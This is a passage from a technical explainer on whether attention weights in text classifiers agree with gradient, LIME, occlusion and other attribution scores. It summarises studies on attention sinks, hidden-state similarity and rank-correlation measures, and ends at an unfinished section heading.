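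Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives the full gradient × input score, αₜsₜ + αₜ(sₜ − f)aₜ, where aₜ is the relevance score. For the full stop this is 0.44 × aₜ. This score is hard to interpret because adding a constant to all the relevance scores changes it but leaves every attention weight the same. If "was" has a relevance score of 0, the full stop must have a relevance score of 1.39 to get four times the attention weight of "was", and its gradient × input score is 0.61. Lowering all the relevance scores by 1.39 changes the full stop's gradient × input score to 0, although the weights and the logit stay the same.

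Since αₜ multiplies both terms, a token with almost no attention also has almost no gradient. Lopardo and colleagues think this explains some of the correlation between attention and gradients, though they warn that it may not hold in deeper models. But when a token's value vector is close to the weighted average, only αₜ × u remains, so a token with a large positive attention weight can still have a negative importance score.

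Their second theorem covers LIME and is an approximation. For one head and a word that occurs once, it says

score ≈ 1.5 × (αₜsₜ − αₜ′sₜ′)

LIME replaces a removed word with the unknown-word token. That token's value contribution at the same position is sₜ′, and αₜ′ is the weight it would have there if the whole text consisted of unknown-word tokens. If a word in a long review has a weight of 0.02 and an s of −4, and the unknown-word token has a weight of 0.01 and an s of −1, LIME gives the word a score of 1.5 × (−0.08 + 0.01) = −0.105. If the replacement also contributed −0.08, LIME would give a strongly negative word a score of about 0. Lopardo and colleagues therefore advise choosing the replacement token's embedding carefully.

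The LIME formula has no term corresponding to sₜ − f because its proof assumes a long text in an even longer input window, where one word hardly changes the sum in the softmax denominator. The formula is unsuitable for a four-token text, where the change in that sum accounts for the full stop's entire score of 0.73.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods (their term for gradients, LIME and other methods applied to a trained model) can offer more useful insights than attention weights, because attention weights don't reflect the transformations that come after attention and are never negative. They add that no method has proved entirely satisfactory.

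The theorems prove that the methods calculate different things. Whether the post-hoc scores are more useful depends partly on what one thinks an explanation should include, and someone who only wants to know how the model distributed its attention weight has no reason to prefer them. Attention scores in this model can also be corrected without any attribution method, since multiplying each weight by its s recovers the signed contributions from the forward pass alone.

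The result is limited because the model is simple, with one layer, no residual connections and no non-linear steps apart from softmax. The LIME theorem also assumes that no word occurs twice. When Lopardo and colleagues ignored this restriction and compared the formula with LIME's output on their test reviews, the mean error (the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores) was 0.808. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how large the LIME scores were.

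Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads and looked at one review that it judged negative. The correlation between LIME's scores and the first layer's mean attention was −0.42, but it rose to 0.67 when the signs of the LIME scores were ignored. So for this review, attention showed reasonably well which words mattered but not in which direction they influenced the prediction. They present this single example only as a first check.

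### Do trained models really attend to full stops?

The weights in the four-token example are invented, and there is reason to expect training to produce better ones. Sun and Lu track how training updates each word and argue that words found mostly in one class tend to end up with high relevance scores, while words spread evenly over both classes do not. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) similarly finds that, in a one-layer classifier, training makes attention select the tokens that correlate with the labels.

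That alone would make "dull" score higher than the full stop, but Sun and Lu's result depends on a scaling factor by which the model divides the relevance scores. If the factor is too large, positive and negative words can get relevance scores of opposite sign. Attention would then be high on the praise in a mixed review and low on the criticism, or the reverse.

Large transformers put a lot of attention weight on tokens with little content. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The largest weights went to punctuation and to the special tokens that BERT adds to every text, such as the separator after each paragraph. They also measured the length of each token's vector after the attention head has transformed it and multiplied it by its weight. By this measure, the same tokens contributed little.

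The weights and the vector lengths cancelled each other out. For the separator, the rank correlation between them was −0.69, so the more weight it received, the shorter its vector tended to be. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret attention to the separator as a way for a head to collect almost nothing. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful, and weight placed on a token with a short vector has little effect on the output.

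They also found that BERT reduces the influence of common words through shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). An attention heatmap therefore doesn't show this adjustment. Vector length isn't a full substitute for an importance score, though, because it has no sign and a long vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect the later layers.

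More recent work calls such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines them by the mismatch between the attention they receive and what they contribute. In decoder-style language models, the first token of the text is often a sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured this token's value vector in five open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Its median length was 0.05 to 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head.

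Models that process both images and text also have sinks. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), the sinks in several such models received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector. Leaving out their contribution barely changed the direction of the output.

A token with a short vector can still affect the output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the sink's vector in Llama-8B points against those of the meaningful tokens, and that a head's output is smallest when the sink has well below 100% of the weight. The sink seems to cancel part of what the other tokens contribute. It also takes weight away from them, as the full stop does in the four-token example, so deleting a sink could change the output more than the size of its vector suggests.

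### When a vector carries other words

The calculations so far assume that the vector at "dull" represents only that word. But in an LSTM or a transformer with several layers, the vectors that attention averages already contain information from other positions.

Suppose that in the four-token example the full stop's s is −2 instead of 0, but only because "dull" comes before it and has affected its hidden state. The logit is now 0.1 + 0 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −1.9. Removing the full stop raises the logit slightly to −1.83, so the full stop scores −0.07. Removing "dull" takes away its own contribution and also returns the full stop's s to 0, so the logit rises to 0.14 and "dull" scores −2.04. Multiplying the weights by the value contributions no longer helps, because α·s assigns the full stop −0.8 that came from "dull". The full stop's weight of 0.4 correctly describes its position, but is misleading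 if read as the importance of the full stop itself.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They computed the gradient of each hidden vector with respect to every input token, took the L2 norms, and divided each norm by their sum to get each token's share. After the first layer, the median share of the token at the vector's own position was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share in 30% of cases.

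These shares come from gradients, so they have the same weaknesses, such as saturation. Brunner and colleagues also found that the original word can usually be recovered from its last-layer vector. They trained a linear function to map each last-layer vector back to an input embedding, then picked the closest token in the same text, which was the right one 93% of the time. A vector can evidently still be recognized as "dull" even when other tokens contributed most of it.

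Their paper also shows that in long texts, infinitely many sets of attention weights produce the same output. This happens because a head in BERT works with value vectors of 64 numbers, and when a text has noticeably more than 64 tokens, some of the vectors are combinations of others. For example, if each vector had just one number and three tokens had the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) would both give an average of 1, but the first heatmap would highlight the outer tokens and the second would highlight the middle one.

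Brunner and colleagues split the attention weights into a part that affects the output, which they call effective attention, and a part that cancels out. In BERT's middle layers, the peak at the separator token vanished when they looked only at effective attention. This doesn't make the original weights arbitrary, since they are the only ones the model computed. But part of what the heatmap shows had no influence on the head's output, so methods that track changes in the output need not reproduce it.

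Information can also reach the prediction through the attention weights. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this a combinatorial shortcut. They added the same four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every movie review and trained a classifier whose attention could fall only on those tokens and the review's first five words. The added tokens contain no information about the film, but the attention weights depended on the whole review.

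In the simplest version, the model put 68% of its attention on "A" for positive reviews and over 93% on the other three letters for negative ones, so the choice of letter encoded the verdict. A heatmap of a positive review would highlight "A", even though the word that made the review positive might be one that attention wasn't allowed to select. Bai and colleagues designed the experiment to provoke this behavior, so it shows that shortcuts can arise, but not how common they are in ordinary classifiers. One of their remedies is to train the later part of the model with random attention weights, so that it can't learn a code, then freeze it and train the attention layer.

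### When the vectors are alike

Attention weights can only matter if the vectors they are averaging differ. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argue that in LSTMs the hidden states are often too similar for this. They measure the similarity by conicity. For hidden states h₁ to hₘ with mean h̄,

conicity = (cos(h₁, h̄) + … + cos(hₘ, h̄)) / m

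The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. High conicity means the hidden states lie in a narrow cone around their mean.

To see why this weakens attention, write each hidden state as the mean plus a difference, hₜ = h̄ + dₜ. The weights sum to 1, so the weighted average is

c = h̄ + α₁d₁ + … + αₘdₘ

The mean of the value contributions reaches the logit in full whatever the attention weights are, so the weights only affect how much each token's difference from the mean counts. In the four-token example, reversing the order of the weights moves the logit from −1.1 to −0.2. If the value contributions were −1.0, −1.1, −1.3 and −1.1 instead, the same reversal would move it only from −1.14 to −1.08, so the prediction would be practically the same even though the heatmap would look completely different.

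Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs with attention for classification, inference, paraphrase detection and question answering. Average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the dataset. Vectors with random directions would have a conicity of 0.02 to 0.30. This range is higher for short texts because each vector makes up more of the mean it is compared with. For m perpendicular vectors of equal length, conicity is 1/√m, or about 0.24 for 18 tokens.

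A conicity of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees from the mean, so calling the vectors "nearly parallel" would be an exaggeration for most of these models. High conicity alone also doesn't show that the attention weights have little effect on the output, because a classifier may react strongly to the small differences between the vectors and ignore what they share. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore also shuffled the attention weights, as Jain and Wallace had done, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The ordinary LSTM's output changed little on several datasets.

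They then tried to remove the cause. Their Diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM with a penalty added to its training objective:

loss = −log p(correct label) + λ × conicity

Training minimizes the loss, so the model has to keep its hidden states apart while it learns the task. The penalty's weight, λ, was 0.5 for most datasets. Average conicity fell to between 0.04 and 0.24. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the ordinary LSTM's, for example 88.5% compared with 89.5% on IMDB movie reviews, but it fell from 63.1% to 58.2% on questions about CNN news articles. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output considerably. The new attention weights also correlated better with gradients on most datasets, were lower on punctuation, and looked more convincing to human judges.

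A stricter variant, the Orthogonal LSTM, subtracts from each hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier hidden states, instead of using a penalty. This also lowered conicity, but accuracy on the CNN questions dropped further, to 54.3%.

These experiments make it likely that similar hidden states are one cause of the disagreement. They can't separate this cause from mixing, because hidden states that each summarize the whole text will resemble one another, and the penalty probably reduces both the similarity and the mixing. On some datasets, there may have been little context to lose. A simpler network that processes each word separately before attention combines them reached 88.3% on the IMDB reviews, almost the same as the Diversity LSTM. On the easiest of the question-answering tasks, where the model has to connect words to find where a person is,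 the simpler network reached only 42%, while the Diversity LSTM answered every question correctly.

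## How closely do attention scores agree with the other methods?

In the four-token review "film was dull .", attention ranks the full stop first and "dull" second, while occlusion reverses that order if we ignore the signs of its scores. Both rank "film" third and "was" last. Whether that counts as good agreement depends on the measure, and the studies that compare attention with other methods don't all use the same one.

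### Measuring agreement

Kendall τ looks only at the order of the tokens. It takes every pair of tokens and checks whether both methods give the higher score to the same one. If they do, the pair is concordant, and otherwise it is discordant. A text of n tokens has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if there are no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite rankings. The share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means that the methods agree on the order of 70% of the pairs.

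The attention weights in the example are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the occlusion scores are 0.40, 0.12, −1.24 and 0.73. If we ignore the signs, the two methods rank only one of the six pairs differently, "dull" and the full stop, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If we keep the signs, "dull" drops from the highest occlusion score to the lowest, below "film" and "was". The methods then rank two pairs differently, and τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The first comparison is fairer because attention has no sign, but the second matters to anyone who wants to know which words counted against the film.

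The Pearson correlation r uses the sizes of the scores. For scores aₜ and bₜ with means ā and b̄,

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

Pearson's r also runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when one list is an increasing linear function of the other. In the example, r is 0.72 without the signs and 0.03 with them.

Jensen-Shannon divergence treats both lists as shares of a whole. Attention weights already add up to 1, and one can turn other scores into shares by dropping their signs and dividing by their sum. For shares pₜ and qₜ with the midpoint mₜ = (pₜ + qₜ)/2,

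JSD = ½ Σ pₜ ln(pₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σ qₜ ln(qₜ/mₜ)

Lower divergence means closer agreement. It is 0 for identical lists and ln 2, about 0.69, for lists that give all their weight to different tokens. The occlusion scores in the example become shares of 0.16, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.29, and their divergence from the attention weights is 0.02.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored tokens that two methods have in common. With the signs ignored, the overlap in the example is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. A stricter version counts a token only if it has the same rank in both lists, which gives 0 for k = 2 as well. Two random rankings of n tokens have an expected overlap of k/n, so the overlap tends to rise with k even if the methods are unrelated.

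Kendall τ gives every pair of words the same weight, even when neither word matters much. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with a made-up example, the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." The scores for the first six words rise from 0.01 to 0.06 under one method and fall from 0.06 to 0.01 under the other. Both methods give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80. Most people would say the two explanations agree. But the first six words form 15 discordant pairs and "great" adds only 6 concordant ones, so τ is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

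Real heatmaps can show a similar mismatch. Neely and colleagues show how six methods score the words in one sentence from a movie review. Five of the six highlight "technically", and the heatmaps look roughly alike, but the average τ between the methods is only 0.01.

Pearson has the opposite weakness, because one or two large scores can determine the result. If the Rashomon sentence ended in a separate full stop that the first method scored 1 and the second scored 0, the correlation would drop from 0.99 to 0.62. This matters for attention, which often puts a lot of weight on punctuation.

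Kendall's τ and Pearson's r are also on different scales. When two lists of scores follow a joint normal distribution, r equals sin(πτ/2), so a τ of 0.4 corresponds to an r of 0.59. Importance scores are rarely normally distributed, but a Pearson correlation somewhat above τ does not by itself indicate noise among the low-ranked words.

Studies often report how many of their correlations are statistically significant, which depends heavily on the length of the text. If two methods ranked n tokens independently and at random, τ would average 0 with a standard deviation of

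√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

A τ is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least about 1.96 standard deviations from 0. That threshold is a τ of 0.33 for a sentence of 19 tokens, 0.10 for a review of 179 tokens, and 0.03 for a hospital record of 2,188 tokens. A τ of 0.03 means agreement on 51.5% of the pairs, so significant agreement in a long text is unlikely to be pure chance but can still be weak.

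### Attention on a recurrent network

Jain and Wallace measured τ on twelve datasets. Seven are classification tasks with two labels, such as distinguishing positive from negative movie reviews, posts about hockey from posts about baseball, or hospital discharge summaries with a diabetes code from those without one. Four are question-answering tasks, one with CNN news articles and three with short artificial stories from the bAbI collection. The twelfth, SNLI, is a natural language inference task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

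They trained two main types of model on each dataset. One is the BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads in both directions. The other, which they call the average encoder, passes each word's embedding through a small layer separately, so each word's vector contains no information about other words. It then averages these vectors using the attention weights.

For their gradient scores, they took the absolute value of the output's slope with respect to the number that marks a word as present, which equals the absolute value of gradient × input. They held the attention weights fixed, so the scores ignore any effect a word has by changing those weights. They did this because a heatmap shows the weights the model actually used, and they wanted to know how much the output would change in response to each word under those weights. For occlusion, they deleted one word at a time and measured the total variation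 distance between the old and new output probabilities. With two labels, this is the absolute change in the probability of either one. The model recomputes its attention weights after every deletion, so the occlusion scores don't depend on the choice to hold the weights fixed.

The following table shows some of their results. Where they report the classes separately, it gives the lowest and highest class average.

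| Dataset | Average tokens per text | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Share of these that are significant | Attention and occlusion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, average encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (movie review sentences) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 58–59% | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (movie reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 99–100% | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 31–48% | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
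| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 100% | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 99% | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 67 | 0.17 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 46–57% | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Across all twelve datasets, the mean τ between attention and gradients on the BiLSTM ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. The two methods therefore put between 54% and 74% of word pairs in the same order, compared with an average of 50% for random ordering. For the 51-word review with "waste", τ was 0.29, which means they agreed on the order of about 65% of its 1,275 pairs. The first two rows show the effect of length, since τ is practically the same in both but the share of significant results rises from under 60% to nearly 100%.

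Agreement on individual texts varies a lot around these averages. On SST, the standard deviation was about 0.2, so a mean of 0.4 includes sentences where the two methods largely agree and others where they hardly agree.

Agreement was much higher for the average encoder, with mean values from 0.48 to 0.84. Some of this agreement arises because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradient. As in the four-token example, a word with very little attention weight then can't get a high gradient × input score. But attention also agreed better with occlusion, which doesn't hold the weights fixed, and τ was about 0.375 higher on average than for the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower for the BiLSTM because its hidden states mix information from many words.

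On the bAbI task, the average encoder's attention weights closely match its gradients (high τ), but the encoder doesn't do this task well. It was about as accurate as the BiLSTM at classification, but much worse at answering questions.

Jain and Wallace also compared gradients with occlusion, and on the BiLSTM these two methods agreed more closely with each other than either did with attention. The average τ between gradients and occlusion was more than 0.2 higher than between attention and occlusion, and about 0.25 higher than between attention and gradients. The only exception was SNLI, where occlusion did not agree more closely with gradients than with attention. Gradients and occlusion would be expected to agree closely, since gradient × input estimates the effect of removing a word.

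Jain and Wallace use the agreement between gradients and occlusion to answer the objection that noise among unimportant words lowers τ. They argue that such noise should lower this agreement as much as it lowers agreement with attention, and it doesn't. This makes noise less likely to be the whole explanation, but attention weights may still be noisier than the other scores for low-ranked words, which would lower only the correlations that involve attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that agreement may be strong for only the top words, but say it would be difficult to choose how many words to count.

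Their results were broadly similar when they computed the attention weights with the dot product that transformers use instead of a learned function, but all their models had only one attention layer.

### Higher numbers from Pearson

Mohankumar and colleagues avoided Kendall τ because low-ranked words make it noisy. They converted gradient and Integrated Gradients scores into shares that add up to 1, then compared them with attention by Pearson correlation and Jensen-Shannon divergence. They did this for an ordinary LSTM and for their Diversity LSTM, whose training keeps the hidden states from becoming too similar. The table shows the mean Pearson correlations for six of their 14 test sets.

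| Dataset | Gradients, ordinary LSTM | Gradients, Diversity LSTM | Integrated Gradients, ordinary LSTM | Integrated Gradients, Diversity LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.19 | 0.58 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
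| SNLI | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Even for the ordinary LSTM, Mohankumar and colleagues report much closer agreement between attention and gradients than Jain and Wallace's results would suggest. On IMDB, Jain and Wallace found a τ of 0.37, which would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.55 for normally distributed scores, while Mohankumar and colleagues report 0.80. The gap is much wider on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace found a τ of 0.08 to 0.13 and Mohankumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72. This is probably because attention and gradients give high scores to a few of the same words but rank the rest differently. That is hard to confirm from the published averages, because the two studies also trained different LSTMs.

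The Diversity LSTM raised the correlation between attention and gradients on 13 of the 14 test sets. Mohankumar and colleagues report an average relative rise of 65%, but two datasets with very low starting values account for much of it. The correlation rose by more than 300% on the bAbI task in the table and by about 200% on Quora, while the median rise was about 31%. The average correlation still rose substantially, from 0.54 to 0.76.

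The exception was SNLI, where the correlation fell for both gradients and Integrated Gradients. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, for which lower values mean closer agreement, also fell on SNLI, from 0.11 to 0.10 for gradients and from 0.16 to 0.13 for Integrated Gradients. On tweets about drug side effects, both measures rose for gradients, the correlation from 0.65 to 0.80 and the divergence from 0.08 to 0.12. So on two of the 14 test sets, whether the new training method brought attention closer to gradients depends on the measure.

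### From an LSTM to DistilBERT

Neely and colleagues extended the comparison to newer attribution methods and to a transformer. They used two sets of movie reviews (SST-2 and IMDb), two sets of text pairs for natural language inference (SNLI and MNLI), and a set of paired Quora questions that the model classifies as duplicates or not. On each dataset, they trained three copies of a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and three copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and explained each copy's predictions for 500 test texts. To save time, they left out movie reviews longer than 240 tokens, which removed about 22% of the IMDb texts.

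The BiLSTM has one attention layer, so its attention scores are the raw weights. DistilBERT's scores come from attention rollout. The table shows the mean τ between these scores and those from three attribution methods.

| Dataset | LIME, BiLSTM | Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | DeepLIFT, BiLSTM | LIME, DistilBERT | Integrated Gradients, DistilBERT | DeepLIFT, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
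| IMDb | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| SST-2 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| MNLI | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Quora | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

No value is higher than 0.32. DeepLIFT agreed with attention more than the other two methods did in eight of the ten comparisons, though usually by a small margin. Agreement again varied widely around the averages. On SST-2, the τ between the BiLSTM's attention and Integrated Gradients had a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.26. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the two rankings were negatively correlated for about a third of the sentences.

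Neely and colleagues also calculated Pearson correlations and got similar results, so the choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the low agreement in their study, even if it explains much of the difference between Jain and Wallace's figures and those of Mohankumar and colleagues.

One might blame the attention-based scores for all of this, were it not for how the attribution methods compare with one another:

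| Dataset | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, BiLSTM | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, DistilBERT | LIME and Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | LIME and Integrated Gradients, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| MNLI | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Quora | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| SNLI | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

On the BiLSTM, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave nearly the same rankings for SST-2 sentences, but on DistilBERT their rankings were almost unrelated. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, averages the results over all five datasets and leaves out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant. The attribution methods had an average τ of 0.43 with one another on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Attention's average τ with them was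 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. So on DistilBERT, attention rollout agreed with the attribution methods slightly better than they agreed with one another.

Part of the drop may come from DeepLIFT's lack of a rule for the products in DistilBERT's attention layers. But DeepLIFT also lacks a rule for the products in an LSTM's gates, and it still matched Integrated Gradients on the LSTM for the movie reviews. LIME and Integrated Gradients, neither of which needs special rules, also agreed less on DistilBERT for every dataset.

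Randomness in the methods probably also lowers agreement. Grad-SHAP works like Integrated Gradients, but with random sampling. τ between the two was 0.65 to 0.97 on the BiLSTM and only 0.39 to 0.55 on DistilBERT. If such similar methods correlate this weakly on DistilBERT, a τ of 0.2 between quite different methods looks less surprising. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both estimate SHAP values, had a τ of 0.81 on the BiLSTM for SST-2 and 0.04 on DistilBERT.

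The type of task affected agreement mainly for the BiLSTM. Its average agreement across all methods, including attention, was 0.42 for the movie reviews and 0.23 for the tasks with two texts. Neely and colleagues saw no such clear difference for DistilBERT, where agreement was low everywhere.

Attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes, agreed with the five attribution methods no better than rollout did. Its mean τ with them ranged from 0.02 to 0.24 on four datasets. IMDb was not tested because the computation took too long on its long texts. The published Quora values for Integrated Gradients (0.24) and DeepLIFT (0.04) appear to be swapped, since the related methods Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP have values of 0.02 and 0.23. Correcting the swap would not change the range.

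This result is a little surprising because, as Neely and colleagues note, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved in 2021 that attention flow scores are Shapley values. But Shapley values only divide up a total. Attention flow divides the amount of attention that can pass through the network, while SHAP divides a change in the model's output, so their scores need not agree.

These values may not hold for the large language models of 2026, which are far larger than the BiLSTM (about 12.6 million trainable parameters) and DistilBERT (about 67 million). In many of the newer models, the first token is an attention sink, so the result could also depend on whether the ranking includes that token.

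### Explaining a summary

Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, compared attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Gradient SHAP (also called Grad-SHAP) on two transformer models that write text, BART and PEGASUS. They used BART to summarize 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset in one sentence each, and PEGASUS to write longer summaries of 500 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each article, they combined the token scores into one score per sentence to estimate which sentences mattered for the summary.

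On XSum, attention and DeepLIFT agreed most by every measure. They put 75% of the sentence pairs in the same order, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.50 if there are no ties. Their Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, was 0.64. LIME was the outlier. It put 54% of the pairs in the same order as attention did, and its Spearman correlation with attention was 0.1.

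For CNN and Daily Mail articles, attention and DeepLIFT still had the largest top-k overlap. But when Aswani and Shetty compared the whole ranking, attention and Gradient SHAP agreed most. Attention and Gradient SHAP had a Spearman correlation of 0.44 and agreed on 66% of the pairs, compared with 0.38 and 64% for attention and DeepLIFT.

These values are higher than most of those for single words on DistilBERT. One reason may be that combining token scores into sentence scores partly cancels out their noise. The models, the task and the way of reading attention also differ, so the comparison can't show that attention explains summaries better than classifications.

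Attention and DeepLIFT shared 75% of their top 11 sentences on XSum and 60% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Aswani and Shetty attribute the generally lower agreement on the second dataset to its longer, more complex texts. But longer articles also reduce the overlap expected by chance. XSum articles average about 431 words and the CNN and Daily Mail articles about 760, or roughly 22 and 38 sentences at 20 words per sentence. Two random rankings would therefore share about 50% of their top 11 sentences on XSum and 29% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Relative to chance, agreement on the two datasets is much more similar.

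The same problem affects their proposed remedy. They grouped each article's sentences into clusters with similar content, explained each cluster separately, and averaged the agreement. For attention and DeepLIFT on XSum, the overlap of the top four sentences rose above 85%. But a cluster has fewer sentences than the whole article, so the top four are a larger share of it and overlap more by chance. The Spearman correlation between the two methods, which doesn't rise just because there are fewer sentences, fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

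### Training models to reduce disagreement

Mohankumar and colleagues changed the training of an LSTM to bring its attention closer to gradients. Jukić and colleagues asked whether similar training would also bring the attribution methods closer to one another. They compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP. They did not include attention scores, and they left out LIME because it would have taken too long on full test sets. They again used DistilBERT and a BiLSTM with attention, on four datasets: SST, IMDB, a set of movie snippets labelled as subjective or objective (SUBJ), and a set of questions that ask about either a person or a thing (TREC).

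They tried two penalties. One is conicity, the penalty from the Diversity LSTM. The other, called tying, penalizes the distance between each hidden state hₜ and the embedding eₜ of the word at its position:

tying = (‖h₁ − e₁‖² + … + ‖hₙ − eₙ‖²) / n

Tying pulls each hidden state towards the embedding of its own word. Since different words have different embeddings, this should also keep the states apart. The table shows the average τ over all pairs of methods.

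| Dataset | BiLSTM, no penalty | BiLSTM, conicity | BiLSTM, tying | DistilBERT, no penalty | DistilBERT, conicity | DistilBERT, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| SST | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| TREC | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| IMDB | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Tying raised agreement in every case, while conicity did so less reliably. The penalized models lost at most 3 points out of 100 on the F1 score, which combines how many of the model's positive labels are right with how many of the positives it finds. Jukić and colleagues conclude that hidden states that mix many words make the attribution methods disagree, just as they make attention hard to interpret. The experiment supports this, but the penalties change more than the mixing. On DistilBERT, for example, tying also made the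 model less confident.

The BiLSTM averages overstate agreement because they include pairs of nearly identical methods. Without a penalty, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP gave identical rankings on that model, so one of the six pairs always scores 1. Leaving out the two pairs that compare a method with its own SHAP variant lowers the SST average from 0.50 to about 0.33.

Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson over Kendall because it gave higher agreement throughout. That isn't a strong argument on its own, because the two coefficients have different scales. For DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with the BiLSTM on SST, they found a Kendall τ of 0.35 and a Pearson correlation of 0.54, close to the 0.52 that normally distributed scores with the same τ would have. The Rashomon example is a better reason to prefer Pearson for readers who mainly care about the highest-scored words.

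That τ of 0.35 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.87 that Neely and colleagues measured for the same two methods, on the same type of BiLSTM and the same movie review sentences. On IMDB, the values are 0.28 and 0.73. Both groups used the same software library for the attribution methods. They started from different pretrained word embeddings, and Jukić and colleagues report agreement after the last training epoch (one pass through the training data), while Neely and colleagues stopped training when the results no longer improved. It isn't obvious that either difference could have such a large effect. On DistilBERT, both groups measured low values, 0.10 and 0.05 on SST. A single figure for how well two methods agree on "an LSTM" is therefore suspect, even when it comes from a careful study.

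Jukić and colleagues found that the attribution methods agreed least on easy texts, which the model classified correctly after all five training epochs. They had expected the least agreement on difficult texts. On SUBJ, the average Pearson correlation was 0.28 for easy texts and 0.48 for ambiguous ones, which the model classified correctly two or three times out of five. The difference was smaller on the other datasets but went in the same direction.

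Their explanation is that an easy text contains many words that would each justify the label. Small changes then barely affect the model's output, which leaves gradient-based methods with little to measure, much as in the saturation problem. They also found that when the model was more confident, its internal representation of a text tended to change less in response to small changes in the embeddings (correlation −0.39). This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. With tying, this correlation almost disappeared, and agreement on the easy SUBJ texts rose from 0.28 to 0.52.

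## Do people pick the same words as the methods?

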